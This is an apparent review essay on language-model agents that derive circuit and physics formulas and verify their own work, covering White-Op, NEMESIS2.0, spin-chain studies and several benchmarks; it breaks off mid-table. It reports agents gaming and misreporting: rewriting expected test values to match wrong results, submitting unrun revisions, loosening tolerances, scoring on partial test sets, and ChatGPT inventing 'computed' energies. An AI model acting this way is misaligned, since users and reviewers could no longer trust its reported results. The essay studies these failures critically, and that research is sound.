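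Hypothesis B1, which requires the poles to be far apart, also failed. The agent's formulas put them at 130 and 191.8 kHz, a ratio of only 1.5, so b1²/(4·b0·b2) is 0.37, while B1 requires it to be much greater than one. Because the value is below one, the exact roots of the agent's shortened denominator are a complex pair. The actual circuit had two real poles only because the terms the agent dropped made b1 larger.

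A solver that had to satisfy B1 in terms of the shortened coefficients couldn't have returned this design, even if the program had treated "much greater than" as "greater than". The agent may have left B1 out of the program, or the program may have tested it using fuller expressions and a very loose margin. In the full circuit the ratio is about 2.6, which would pass a test that required only a value above one or two. Either way, writing the hypothesis down didn't safeguard the derivation that depended on it.

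In its diagnosis, the agent correctly identified the assumption that did the most damage but missed two others that were already on its list.

### Why one new condition was enough

Enforcing B1 alone wouldn't have fixed the amplifier. With a factor of ten, B1 would keep the poles about 38 times apart. But the gain was about 2,900, so the upper pole would still have been far below the predicted GBW, and the formula's result would have been nearly nine times too high. Without the zero's contribution, the phase margin would still have been only about 6 degrees.

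C3 also enforces B1. The GBW is the gain multiplied by the lower pole, so an upper pole of at least twice the GBW is at least 2 × gain times the lower pole. The specification requires a gain above 1,000, so the upper pole must be more than 2,000 times the lower one.

C3 also limits the product CL/R1. The upper pole can't be higher than G2/CL in radians per second, so C3 requires G2/CL to be at least 2·G1/Cm. Rearranging this gives

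CL/R1 ≤ G2·Cm / (2·G1·R1).

G1·R1 is the gain of the first stage. If that gain is 60, the product is less than 1% of G2·Cm, so the agent can safely drop the product.

The second round of the design confirms that the repair went further than the agent's explanation.

| Quantity | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 67.23 dB | 67.24 dB |
| GBW | 1.06 MHz | 0.94 MHz |
| Phase margin | 65.0° | 67.0° |
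| Zero | 38.8 MHz | 152 MHz |
| Lower pole, as printed | about 2.89 kHz | 2.79 kHz |
| Upper pole | 2,119.7 kHz | 2,180 kHz |

The upper pole is now within 3% of its predicted value, so the terms dropped from b1 have fallen from about 170% of the term kept to about 3%. The predicted upper pole is exactly twice the predicted GBW because the solver took the design to the limit that C3 allows. The factor of 2 in that condition therefore largely determined the amplifier's speed.

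The same number accounts for about 10 percentage points of the remaining error in GBW, and the dropped terms add a few more. A stricter condition would make the prediction more accurate but would also rule out faster designs.

Two things in the second table are inconsistent. The first is the lower pole. A gain of 67.23 dB is a factor of 2,299, and multiplying it by 2.89 kHz gives 6.6 MHz, not the table's 1.06 MHz. The numbers agree if the lower pole is 2.89 thousand radians per second, or 460 Hz. Converting the simulated pole the same way gives the simulated GBW of 0.94 MHz. The first table used kilohertz correctly, so the units changed between rounds. The mislabelling didn't affect the design.

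The predicted frequency of the zero is 74.5% below the simulated one, compared with an error of 0.11% in the first round. The agent's formula for the zero keeps both of the large products that nearly cancel, and its only approximation is omitting one small term in a0. None of the hypotheses can account for an error of this size, so it probably comes from a mistake in the code or in the agent's records. The error made little difference to the result because both frequencies are far above the GBW. Moving the zero from 38.8 to 152 MHz changes the phase margin by about one degree.

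Nothing triggered another iteration of the loop, because the specifications were met and the main predictions were close. Stopping there is sensible for someone who only needs this amplifier, but riskier for someone who wants to reuse the formulas, because a wrong value for the zero could matter in a faster design.

### Nine circuits and three kinds of search

Chen and colleagues compared White-Op with three methods that treat the simulator as a black box. These methods use no formulas and simulate one set of component values after another. Genetic search combines and mutates the best designs so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next design. Reinforcement learning trains a program to make changes that raise the score. Each method had ten trials on each of the nine circuits, averaging about 15 minutes each.

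The score was the figure of merit that White-Op's solver maximises. A separate tool then converted every design into transistors for a 180-nanometre manufacturing process, with no further adjustment. A method failed on a circuit if the average phase margin at the transistor level was outside 45 to 90 degrees.

| Method | Circuits that worked with transistors | Average behavioural-level score, relative to White-Op |
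|---|---|---|
| White-Op | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 4 of 9 | 2.87 |
| Genetic search | 3 of 9 | 11.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 of 9 | 4.09 |

The three searches found designs that looked far better than White-Op's at the behavioural level, but at the transistor level all three failed on the same five three-stage amplifiers. Their phase margins on these were usually below −100 degrees, which means the circuits would oscillate. White-Op's average phase margins were between 56 and 77 degrees on all nine circuits.

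This is strong evidence that White-Op's designs are more robust than those of a search that optimises only the score. The average prediction error of 8.52% is low partly because it includes gain, which was predicted to within 1% in decibels on every circuit. The average predicted GBW differed from the simulated average by up to 28%. For one of the three-stage circuits, the formulas predicted a phase margin of 57 degrees, but behavioural simulation gave 42.5, below the specification. The phase margin rose to 56 degrees with transistors, so in this case the effects missing from the simple model happened to help.

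When a search did produce a working circuit, it sometimes scored higher than White-Op's design. On a two-stage amplifier with a resistor in series with the compensation capacitor, the three searches scored between 7 and 9 times as high as White-Op at the transistor level. Bayesian optimisation also did better on the other two-stage amplifiers, although only slightly on one. White-Op was clearly ahead on the one three-stage amplifier where every method succeeded.

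Chen and colleagues describe the order of the scores as reversed once the designs are converted to transistors. This is true of the number of working circuits but not of the average score. Even if each failure counts as zero, White-Op averages 169, below reinforcement learning (174), Bayesian optimisation (182) and genetic search (199). Most of the searches' total comes from a single circuit, so the average is a poor guide to which method to use. An engineer who needs a working three-stage amplifier would still choose White-Op.

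### What made the designs robust

Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the written hypotheses, which keep the poles and zeros in safe positions. The C3 example makes this plausible. Stray capacitances in real transistors move the poles, but a design with the upper pole at twice the GBW can tolerate some movement.

White-Op's designs were robust because they had more room for error. The behavioural model described them no more accurately than it described the designs from Bayesian optimisation. The average difference between the behavioural and transistor levels was 55% to 94% for White-Op. For Bayesian optimisation, it was 43% to 88% on the four circuits where that method succeeded, and it was smaller than White-Op's on three of those four.

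Speed is a much simpler explanation for some of that room. On the five circuits where every search failed, the designs from Bayesian optimisation had average GBWs of 28 to 49 MHz at the behavioural level, while White-Op's had 1.8 to 3.3 MHz. Their phase margins at that level were nearly the same, around 60 degrees. Small stray capacitances have more effect at higher frequencies, so the faster designs were more exposed to what the behavioural model omitted. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because some fast designs survived and genetic search failed on one circuit with a GBW of only 6 MHz.

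The searches had no comparable safety margins. They had to meet the specifications and maximise the score, and the specifications did not limit where the poles could be. An engineer using such a search would normally add a limit after seeing the first design oscillate, as White-Op's agent did. The simulator can calculate pole positions, so a search could reject any design whose second pole is below twice the GBW. A fairer comparison would give the search that rule, or ask for a lower GBW, and then count how many of the nine circuits still failed.

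Chen and colleagues also didn't run White-Op without its written hypotheses. That test would show whether the hypotheses made the designs robust, or whether Gemini 3 Pro, with simulation results to learn from, would have chosen cautious designs anyway.

The White-Op paper responds to concerns about the large transistor-level differences by arguing that the behavioural model's limitations affect every method alike and aren't a fault of White-Op. This is a fair defence of the comparison, since all four methods used the same model and conversion tool. But it doesn't tell a designer how fast the finished amplifier will be, or show which part of White-Op made its designs survive the conversion. The test is also stricter than normal practice because the circuits were converted without further adjustment, whereas a designer would resize the transistors before giving up on a circuit.

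### Simulating transistors in the loop

An agent can correct some model error if it gets feedback from simulations that use detailed transistor models. *A Self-Calibrating Framework for Analog Circuit Sizing Using LLM-Derived Analytical Equations* (Bujana and Karsilayan, 2026) takes this approach with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude reads a netlist and writes a Python function that calculates every transistor's size from the specifications. A program simulates the resulting circuit with these models and measures how each transistor behaves. It returns the measurements to Claude, along with a comparison of predicted and simulated performance, and Claude revises the function.

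The method met all specifications in all 60 runs on twelve amplifiers, even though its first predictions were often poor. Before any feedback, the median error in gain-bandwidth product (GBW) was 23%, and a few very inaccurate estimates raised the mean to 499%. After three rounds of feedback, the median was down to 10%. For one single-stage amplifier, the first GBW prediction had a median error of 2,776%, yet the runs needed an average of only 2.6 rounds of revision. The circuit that needed the most rounds, an average of 7.4, started with an error of 23%.

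Bujana and Karsilayan conclude that the equations need to show which transistor affects which specification, and in which direction, but don't have to give accurate numbers. This is a lower standard than White-Op's, which treats a wrong prediction as a fault in itself. Bujana and Karsilayan instruct the model to go by the simulated phase margin if it is fine, even when the model predicted a terrible one. This is an efficient way to find a working design, but it can leave a wrong formula uncorrected if the amplifier meets its specifications anyway.

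The published code contains a condition that White-Op's agent missed. In its first attempt at a two-stage amplifier, before any simulation, the model set the second stage's current high enough to put the upper pole at 2.2 times the GBW. The shared prompt requires formulas for both poles but doesn't include this inequality. One excerpt doesn't show how often the model includes the condition, but it is standard for this type of amplifier, and a newer model may well include it without a failure first.

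Bujana and Karsilayan also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The White-Op experiments did not include this kind of test. The table gives the results with Claude Opus 5 on the hardest amplifier.

| What the model did without | Successful runs | Mean rounds in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 5 | 7.4 |
| Measured transistor data | 5 of 5 | 4.0 |
| History, and comparison of predictions with results | 3 of 5 | 6.0 |
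| Structured design method, history and comparison | 4 of 5 | 6.5 |
| All of these | 5 of 5 | 11.0 |

In the last case the model had only the netlist, the targets, its previous code and the raw simulated performance. It still succeeded every time, though it took longer. Bujana and Karsilayan take the failures in the third and fourth rows as evidence that the history and the structured method improve reliability. But with five runs per row, a difference between three successes and five could easily be due to chance, and the model's success in every run of the last case makes it harder to believe that any one of the removed parts is essential.

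On an ordinary two-stage amplifier, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 both succeeded in every run without the structured method, and needed no more rounds than with it. If White-Op's hypotheses work in the same way, they may do little to help a late-2026 model meet the specifications on simple circuits. They would then be useful because they let someone see why the design works. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model in these tests always had to write its equations as code, even when it had no instructions about how to reason.

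The measurements weren't enough without the model, because the equations themselves also had to be revised. When Bujana and Karsilayan replaced the model with fixed handwritten equations and updated only the numbers after each simulation, no run met all the specifications within 30 rounds.

### Repairing one equation at a time

White-Op's loop tests the formulas only at the design the solver chooses. *NEMESIS2.0* (Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar, 2026) tests its equations at three deliberately different designs before any optimiser uses them. GPT-5.5 writes an equation for each performance measure, and a program compares each equation with a transistor-level simulation. An equation passes only if its error is at most 5% at all three designs. The program locks the equations that pass and returns the others to the model with the size and direction of their errors.

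For a two-stage amplifier, only 2 of the first 14 equations passed, the ones for gain and power. The first equation for gain-bandwidth product (GBW) multiplied the gain by the bandwidth of the lower pole, so it made the same one-pole assumption as White-Op's equation.

| Version of the GBW equation | Error at design 1 | Error at design 2 | Error at design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +19.4% | +31.1% | +39.4% |
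| Third | −5.1% | +1.4% | +3.9% |
| Fifth | −3.2% | +1.3% | +3.4% |

Between the first and third versions, the model tried a two-pole equation that gave a GBW far too low. The model attributed the error partly to mixing hertz with radians per second, the same confusion that appears in White-Op's second table.

Across the three designs, the bandwidth equation was itself 15% to 17% too high, which accounts for some of the first GBW error. Dividing that part out leaves errors of about 2%, 12% and 21% for simulated GBWs of 17, 34 and 57 MHz, respectively. The remaining error grows with speed, as one would expect if a second pole were not far above the GBW. This is an inference from the published errors, but it suggests that the missing effect was the one White-Op's agent had to discover.

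The final equation corrects the error differently, by dividing by a factor that GPT-5.5 describes as the effect of signal passing through the compensation capacitor. That factor includes the transconductance of the transistor that supplies constant current to the second stage. The transistor's gate is at a fixed voltage, so to a first approximation its transconductance does not affect the signal. The instructions prohibited curve fitting and required a physical reason for every term, yet this doubtful term passed because the numbers came out right. An equation can therefore satisfy a simulation test at several points without correctly explaining the circuit.

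Passing at three designs didn't guarantee that the equations were accurate elsewhere either. Ghosh and colleagues tested the locked equations on 1,000 new sets of transistor sizes for each of seven circuits. They summarise the accuracy as within 5% of simulation, but some of the detailed results are worse. On three of the five amplifiers, the equation for how well the circuit rejects noise from the negative supply was off by an average of 4 to 6 decibels, and their tolerance was 2 decibels. The average error in phase margin was slightly above the 5-degree tolerance on two amplifiers.

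The equations were still useful for finding designs. With them, an optimiser could evaluate about 400 candidates per second, compared with one every seven seconds by full simulation. Ghosh and colleagues ran the optimiser with 100 sets of specifications for each circuit, and 83.3% of the resulting designs met every specification in a final simulation. For the others, the program tightened the target that the design had missed and reran the optimiser, and all passed within five attempts. This method compensates for an error in the formula without finding its cause. It works well when the error is moderate and fairly steady, but no reasonable adjustment to the target would have compensated for a prediction of 377.6 MHz for an amplifier that reached 8.5 MHz.

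Even detailed transistor models leave out the wiring, which adds capacitance that nobody knows exactly until the chip has a layout. *OPERA* (2026) describes an agent that takes an amplifier from specifications to layout, using Claude Opus 5.5 to develop its skills and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 for the repeated design work. The designer teaches the agent with lecture slides, short recipes and worked examples, but never edits the circuit or layout. At set points, the agent has to present two or three simulated options.

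## When the agent runs its own checks

White-Op's loop relies on a simulator and specifications that people supplied. A new derivation often has no ready-made test, so the agent writes the test program, chooses the cases, runs them and reports the outcome. A mistake at any of these steps can make a wrong derivation appear to pass.

Passing a check is weaker evidence that a derivation is correct when wrong derivations often pass too. Suppose that 80% of an agent's derivations are correct and that correct ones always pass. If one in ten wrong derivations also passes, a pass raises the chance that a derivation is correct from 80% to 98%. If nine in ten wrong derivations pass, because the test contains the same mistake as the derivation, a pass raises that chance only to 82%.

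### Tests that miss or repeat the mistake

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined how agents test their own work in finite-element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Agents running on six models wrote programs for 17 tasks and could test and revise them before submitting. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 failed the researchers' independent tests. Language models then classified the weaknesses in the agents' testing of those 249 programs.

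| Weakness in the agent's testing | Share of failed programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on distorted shapes |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole formulation was right |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
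| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| Program changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a revision that it had never run |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would pass |

Many programs had more than one weakness. The percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how often an agent tests badly and still submits a correct program. The classification is also approximate, because the three judging models chose identical labels for only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model decided the rest.

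Asking the same model again is a poor way to correct an error that its answers share. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that several answers from one model often rest on the same hidden assumption, so a majority vote can reinforce that assumption.

### Three unpublished spin chains

An agent can also run a sound test and misreport the result. *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (Pozsgay and Vona, 2026) describes this happening when ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro were given three problems in mathematical physics with no published solutions. ChatGPT solved all three, with corrections along the way. Pozsgay and Vona compare the easiest to an undergraduate exercise and the hardest to an advanced PhD project. In the hardest, ChatGPT found a simplifying structure that surprised them.

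Each problem concerns a spin chain, here a ring of tiny magnets that point up or down. A rule called the Hamiltonian gives the ring's energy. When most magnets point up, the few that point down behave like particles moving around the ring. In 1931 Hans Bethe found a way to solve such systems by guessing that the particles travel as waves and that, when two pass each other, the waves change only by a known factor. The guess leads to equations for the allowed momenta, which give the energies.

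A computer can find the same energies without the guess. It lists every arrangement of the magnets, builds a table of numbers from the Hamiltonian, and calculates the energies from the table. This method, exact diagonalisation, works only for small rings because each extra magnet doubles the number of arrangements, which is already 4,096 for twelve magnets.

For the first chain, with 12 magnets and the paper's coupling strength of 0.6, two particles with opposite momenta p and −p have a total energy of 9.6·cos p. Bethe's equations reduce to e^(10ip) = −1, so the smallest allowed p is π/10 and the energy is 9.13. One of ChatGPT's typical mistakes was an extra minus sign in these equations, which would change the condition to e^(10ip) = 1, the smallest nonzero p to π/5, and the energy to 7.77. Solving the two-particle problem directly gives only 9.13, 5.64, 0, −5.64 and −9.13 for particles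 with zero total momentum, so comparing the energies clearly exposes the error.

The comparison also exposed a more serious mistake. ChatGPT sometimes assumed that equations it had derived for two particles would hold for any number, without checking the conditions this requires. When Pozsgay and Vona showed it the mismatched energies, it switched to the more complicated version of Bethe's method that the problem needed, without being told which method to use.

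In some runs, however, ChatGPT compared its predictions with exact diagonalisation and reported computed energies that matched the predictions but weren't in the spectrum. It did this even after writing and running correct programs. Pozsgay and Vona saw invented energies only when the derivation was wrong and the real numbers would have shown the error. This may be partly because invented energies are harder to notice when the derivation is right. If a model then copies its predictions into the column for computed energies, the copies are correct, and nobody sees that the test result is missing.

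Pozsgay and Vona responded by running exact diagonalisation in a separate program every time. For the published examples, they also started new conversations that didn't contain the Hamiltonian and had ChatGPT write the programs for solving Bethe's equations there, so it couldn't calculate the true energies and adjust its answers to match.

Even this careful check can miss mistakes that leave the energies unchanged. Pozsgay and Vona report that some intermediate formulas were wrong although the final ones were right, and one such mistake seems to remain in their solution of the second chain. In the paper's Hamiltonian, a particle that hops two sites to the right gains a phase of γ. A wave with momentum k should then have energy 2cos(2k − γ) − 2sin(2γ), but the paper has 2k + γ in place of 2k − γ. For a single particle on a ring, every allowed k has a matching −k, so both formulas give the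 same list of energies. The same sign reversal appears throughout the equations for several particles, and it doesn't change the energies there either.

At k = 0 and for γ between 0 and π, the particle moves right according to the corrected formula but left according to the printed one. Pozsgay and Vona suggest using this chain to study flow because it is not symmetric between left and right. Someone who did so with the printed formula could get the direction wrong, even though all the energies agree.

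Agents in other fields have invented results too. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes agents that wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors, and then filled the output files from simple formulas or fixed values. In one task, the plotting program drew exponential curves with decay rates the agent had typed in, instead of using the simulation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that faked calculations were rare and occurred only in the smaller models tested. But the spin-chain runs used some of the strongest models of early 2026, so size alone isn't a safeguard.

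### Impossible problems reported as solved

A model can report its work honestly in prose and still give the wrong verdict. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one made impossible by a single change, such as a load greater than the beam's collapse load. The models worked without tools and had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

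In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees, while in the impossible version the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve" and explained the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

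| Model | Valid problems solved, of 30 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 |

Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain why some models reject more impossible problems than others. GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones.

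Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. An engineer reading the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that reads only the status would count the problem as solved. In five of the 11, the field for giving a reason was empty, so the correction appeared only in the prose. The older Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in eight of its failures, but in five of those it still gave numbers for a state that can't exist.

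The label "cannot solve" doesn't fit well when a model has repaired a problem and then solved it, so Yang and Wang retested four models with the label "flawed" instead. They also asked the models for the type of defect and a reason, but did not add an instruction to check the problem.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, before and after | Valid problems solved, before and after | Both versions right, before and after |
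|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12, 30 | 28, 30 | 12, 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9, 30 | 24, 19 | 8, 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27, 30 | 29, 25 | 26, 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0, 15 | 11, 7 | 0, 7 |

The new form made a large difference for three of the models. It probably prompted some checking as well as clearer reporting, because Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures. Three models also solved fewer valid problems with the new form, although drops of four or five could be partly due to chance.

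Opus 5's scores also varied widely under the original form. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs, then 12 about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed. Most of the 12 failures by the three recent models also came from the gauge problem, where it is natural to ignore one bad reading. The results are good evidence that a status can contradict the reasoning above it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in other engineering work.

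### Hypotheses tested on someone else's simulator

Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, gave agents a simulator they could run but not rewrite. The University of Stuttgart and the drug company AstraZeneca built the system to improve crystallisation, the step in which a drug comes out of solution as solid crystals. The simulator combines physical equations with constants fitted to data. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

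An engineer gives the agents the current settings and a goal, such as a median crystal size of 50 micrometres. One agent turns the request into a list of requirements, and another plans which settings to investigate. A third writes a simulator call that changes only one setting. An ordinary program runs the call, and the agents compare the result with that of the original settings before making a recommendation. They can therefore test a hypothesis such as "slower cooling gives larger crystals" with two runs that differ only in cooling rate.

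In this example, GPT-4o alone gave the obvious answer, which was to slow the cooling from 5.25 to about 3 °C per hour so that the crystals had more time to grow. In the simulator, however, crystals were larger at 5.25 than at 3. This result corrected the direction of the advice, but the agents then recommended cooling even faster without giving a specific rate or reporting any run above 5.25.

Two senior specialists rated the answers to five tasks from one to five, and regarded anything below 3 as unusable.

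| Version | Correctness | Helpfulness | Hypotheses confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.1 | 4.2 | 76% |
| Without the requirements step | 3.4 | 3.8 | 45% |
| Same agents, without simulation | below 3 | below 3 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | below 3 | below 3 | – |

Removing the simulator hurt the results more than removing the requirements step. Without the simulator, the agents' output was about as vague as that of GPT-4o alone, so dividing the work among several agents contributed little by itself. The ratings are probably somewhat biased towards simulation, because the specialists read the full reasoning and could see which versions had used the simulator.

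For the 76% figure, Xia and colleagues counted a hypothesis as confirmed only if the simulation agreed with the prediction and the change moved the process towards the goal. A correct prediction that a change would make matters worse therefore didn't count, and a failed prediction can be the most useful result, as it was for slower cooling. The agents also ran only 64% of the simulations that the users considered necessary. Changing one setting at a time can't show whether the best cooling rate depends on the starting temperature.

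### What makes a check informative

Test code should be written without access to the derivation. Hamdi and colleagues tried this by having one agent write the program and another test it. The tester had the problem statement and could run the program but couldn't read its source code, and only the tester could submit the program. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. The best agent that tested its own work reached 78.8%.

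Some of that gain may come from the models themselves, since neither Astra nor Fable also ran as a single agent with tools for comparison. In one case, though, the tester clearly caught an error that a check against a known solution had missed. With the roles reversed, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material that matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then shifted the material's whole boundary by the same distance, which should have moved every point inside by that distance too. It didn't, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. Even with separate roles, two language models can misread a problem in the same way, and 16 of the 170 programs from these pairs still failed.

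People should also fix the test points and the measure of error before the agent sees any results. In *gwBenchmarks*, a set of gravitational-wave tasks, Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini had scored their models of the wave's shape on only 20 and 64 of the test cases. Other agents replaced the required measure of error. To correct this, the researchers rescored everything on the complete set, using code that the agents could read but not change. For an amplifier formula, the equivalent test set would list capacitor and load values across the whole range a designer might use.

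Some of those points should lie where the formula ought to fail. For the earlier amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and a lower pole at 1 radian per second, the simple GBW formula's result is about 10% too high when the upper pole is at 2,000, but more than three times the true value when it is at 100. A test that shows good agreement in both cases is faulty, perhaps because it compares the formula with itself. White-Op's loop has no step for finding such points. Valid cases are just as necessary. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible mechanics problems but also 14 of the valid ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

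Comparing only the final answer can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the agent uses half the correct output resistance for the amplifier with poles at 1 and 2,000 radians per second. It gets a gain of 500 instead of 1,000 and a lower pole at 2 instead of 1. The GBW formula multiplies the two, so it still gives 1,000. More test points won't help, because the errors cancel for every capacitor value. Comparing the gain or the lower pole separately reveals the mistake, which matters if the design needs a gain of 1,000.

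After the comparison, the agent shouldn't adjust the expected values or the tolerance to obtain a pass. It may correct the formula, but it must then test the new version at new points, because the old ones helped to shape the correction. The version that passes must also be the one that someone uses. An outsider can confirm this only with the saved programs, the starting values for any random numbers and a log of what the agent ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found released code for 83% of systems but released starting values and logs for only 38%.

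## Checking single steps without a simulator

A simulation tests a finished design, so when the design fails, the error could be in any line of the derivation. Other tools check one line at a time. The simplest take seconds and catch small mistakes, while the strictest can establish that an approximation holds for every value in a range.

### Units, extreme cases and trial numbers

Units are the easiest thing to check. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) describes how to check them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated premises. The method stores a quantity's dimensions as a list of exponents. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing one by the other subtracts them. For mass, length, time and electric current, in that order, a transconductance G1 has the exponents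 (−1, −2, 3, 2) and a capacitance Cm has (−1, −2, 4, 2). G1/Cm should be a frequency, and its exponents are (0, 0, −1, 0), which is one over time, as required.

A unit check would catch CL·R1 in place of CL/R1, but would miss a wrong sign or a missing 2π. It also doesn't help decide whether to drop a term from a sum, because the remaining terms have the same units.

Another quick test is to push a variable to an extreme where the answer is known. White-Op's agent tried this on its formula for the amplifier's upper pole,

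G2·Cm / (CL·(Cm + Cp)).

For a very large compensation capacitor Cm, the formula for the higher pole becomes G2/CL, the standard result. As Cm approaches zero, that formula goes to zero and the agent's formula for the lower pole goes to infinity, but the agent wrote only that the stray capacitance Cp limits the pole. A real circuit without a compensation capacitor has two finite, nonzero poles, at 1/(R1·Cp) and 1/(Ro·CL). The formulas therefore fail when Cm is small enough, and the solver then chose the smallest Cm it was allowed. Working out this limit properly would have exposed the problem before the simulation did.

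A formula can be right at both extremes and wrong in between, so it also helps to substitute ordinary numbers. But a few trial points can't show how large an approximation's error gets elsewhere. The NEMESIS2.0 equations, for example, passed at three designs but were less accurate at others.

Computer algebra compares two formulas for all values at once, as SymPy did for the answers in QFT-Bench. It catches almost any slip in the algebra, but it can overlook special cases. For example, SymPy automatically replaces x/x with 1, which is wrong when x is zero. A test of equality will also reject an approximation, because it isn't equal to the expression it replaces. Someone has to work out instead how large the difference can be over the range that matters.

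### A bound on one dropped term

One of White-Op's own steps shows how to answer that question. The constant term in the numerator of the transfer function is

a0 = G1·G2 + G1·Gf/K,

where K is the gain of the first stage. (Chen and colleagues call this gain A1, which is also the name of a hypothesis.) The agent dropped the second term. As Chen and colleagues report, it reasoned that K is at least 40, so the second term is less than 2.5% of the first, "assuming Gf ≈ G2". It then recorded only K ≫ 1 as hypothesis A1 and noted that this was naturally satisfied.

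Dividing the second term by the first gives

(G1·Gf/K) / (G1·G2) = Gf / (K·G2).

With K at 40 or more, the ratio is at most Gf/(40·G2). This bound is 2.5% when Gf equals G2, but 10% when Gf is four times G2. The written hypothesis therefore depends on an unstated one, that Gf doesn't exceed G2, which can only be found by testing over the whole range.

| Test of the dropped term | Result |
|---|---|
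| Units | Passes, since both terms have the units of a transconductance squared |
| Extreme case, with K very large | Passes, since the ratio shrinks to zero |
| Trial numbers: Gf = 15, G2 = 150, K = 60 | Passes, with a ratio of 0.17% |
| All positive values with K ≥ 40 | Fails, since the ratio has no upper limit |
| All positive values with K ≥ 40 and Gf ≤ G2 | Passes, with a ratio of at most 2.5% |

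The agent's other hypotheses don't ensure that the dropped term is small. C1 requires Gf to be at least 1.1 times G1 but sets no upper limit on Gf. The agent also estimated that Cp, which is proportional to G2, lies between 0.1 and 0.8 picofarads, which implies an eightfold range for G2. If Gf can vary over the same range, the dropped term is 20% of the one kept in the worst case, when Gf is largest and G2 is smallest.

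The omission did no harm in the published designs. The agent kept b0 exact, so this term is the only approximation in its formula for low-frequency gain, and the predicted and simulated gains differed by 0.01 dB (about 0.1%) in both rounds. A larger Gf also uses more power, which lowers the solver's score. But an engineer who reused the formula for an amplifier with a strong direct path would have no warning that the approximation could fail. A better hypothesis is Gf ≤ 0.025·K·G2, which is exactly the condition the step requires and allows a larger Gf when the first stage has more gain.

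Hypothesis A2 is meant to justify dropping CL/R1 from b1, but it only requires G2·Cm to be greater than CL/R1, not much greater, so the dropped product could be 99% of the one kept. In the failed first design, the eight dropped products added up to about 1.7 times G2·Cm. If the program enforced A2, CL/R1 contributed less than 1 of that 1.7, and nearly all the rest came from products of 1/Ro with Cm and Cp. The agent had dismissed those products because their factors were small, without comparing them with G2·Cm, which is also small when Cm is.

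### Splitting a range into regimes

Setting every variable to its worst value works when the ratio only rises or only falls as each variable increases. Many expressions behave differently in different parts of their range, and the hard part is deciding where to divide it. *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025) uses a language model to choose the divisions and Mathematica, a computer algebra system, to do the proof.

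O-Forge proves that one expression never exceeds some constant multiple of another. Mathematicians write this as f ≪ g, though engineers use the same symbol for "much less than". The model proposes how to split the domain into parts. Mathematica then replaces the expression in each part with its largest terms, and its Resolve function tries to prove the bound for every value in that part. Khaitan and Ganesh didn't let the model choose the largest terms, because Gemini got them right only sporadically.

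Their main example is a sum over d = 0, 1, 2 and so on, without end:

S = Σ (2d + 1) / [2h² · (1 + d(d+1)/h²) · (1 + d(d+1)/(h²m²))²].

The claim is that S is at most a constant multiple of 1 + log(m²). Each bracket is 1 plus a term that grows with d. That term begins to exceed 1 near d = h in the first bracket and near d = hm in the second, so these are the natural places to split the sum. The last column of the table gives the approximate totals when h is large.

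| Range of d | Approximate term | Total over the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to h | (d + 1)/h² | 1/2 |
| h to hm | 1/d | log m |
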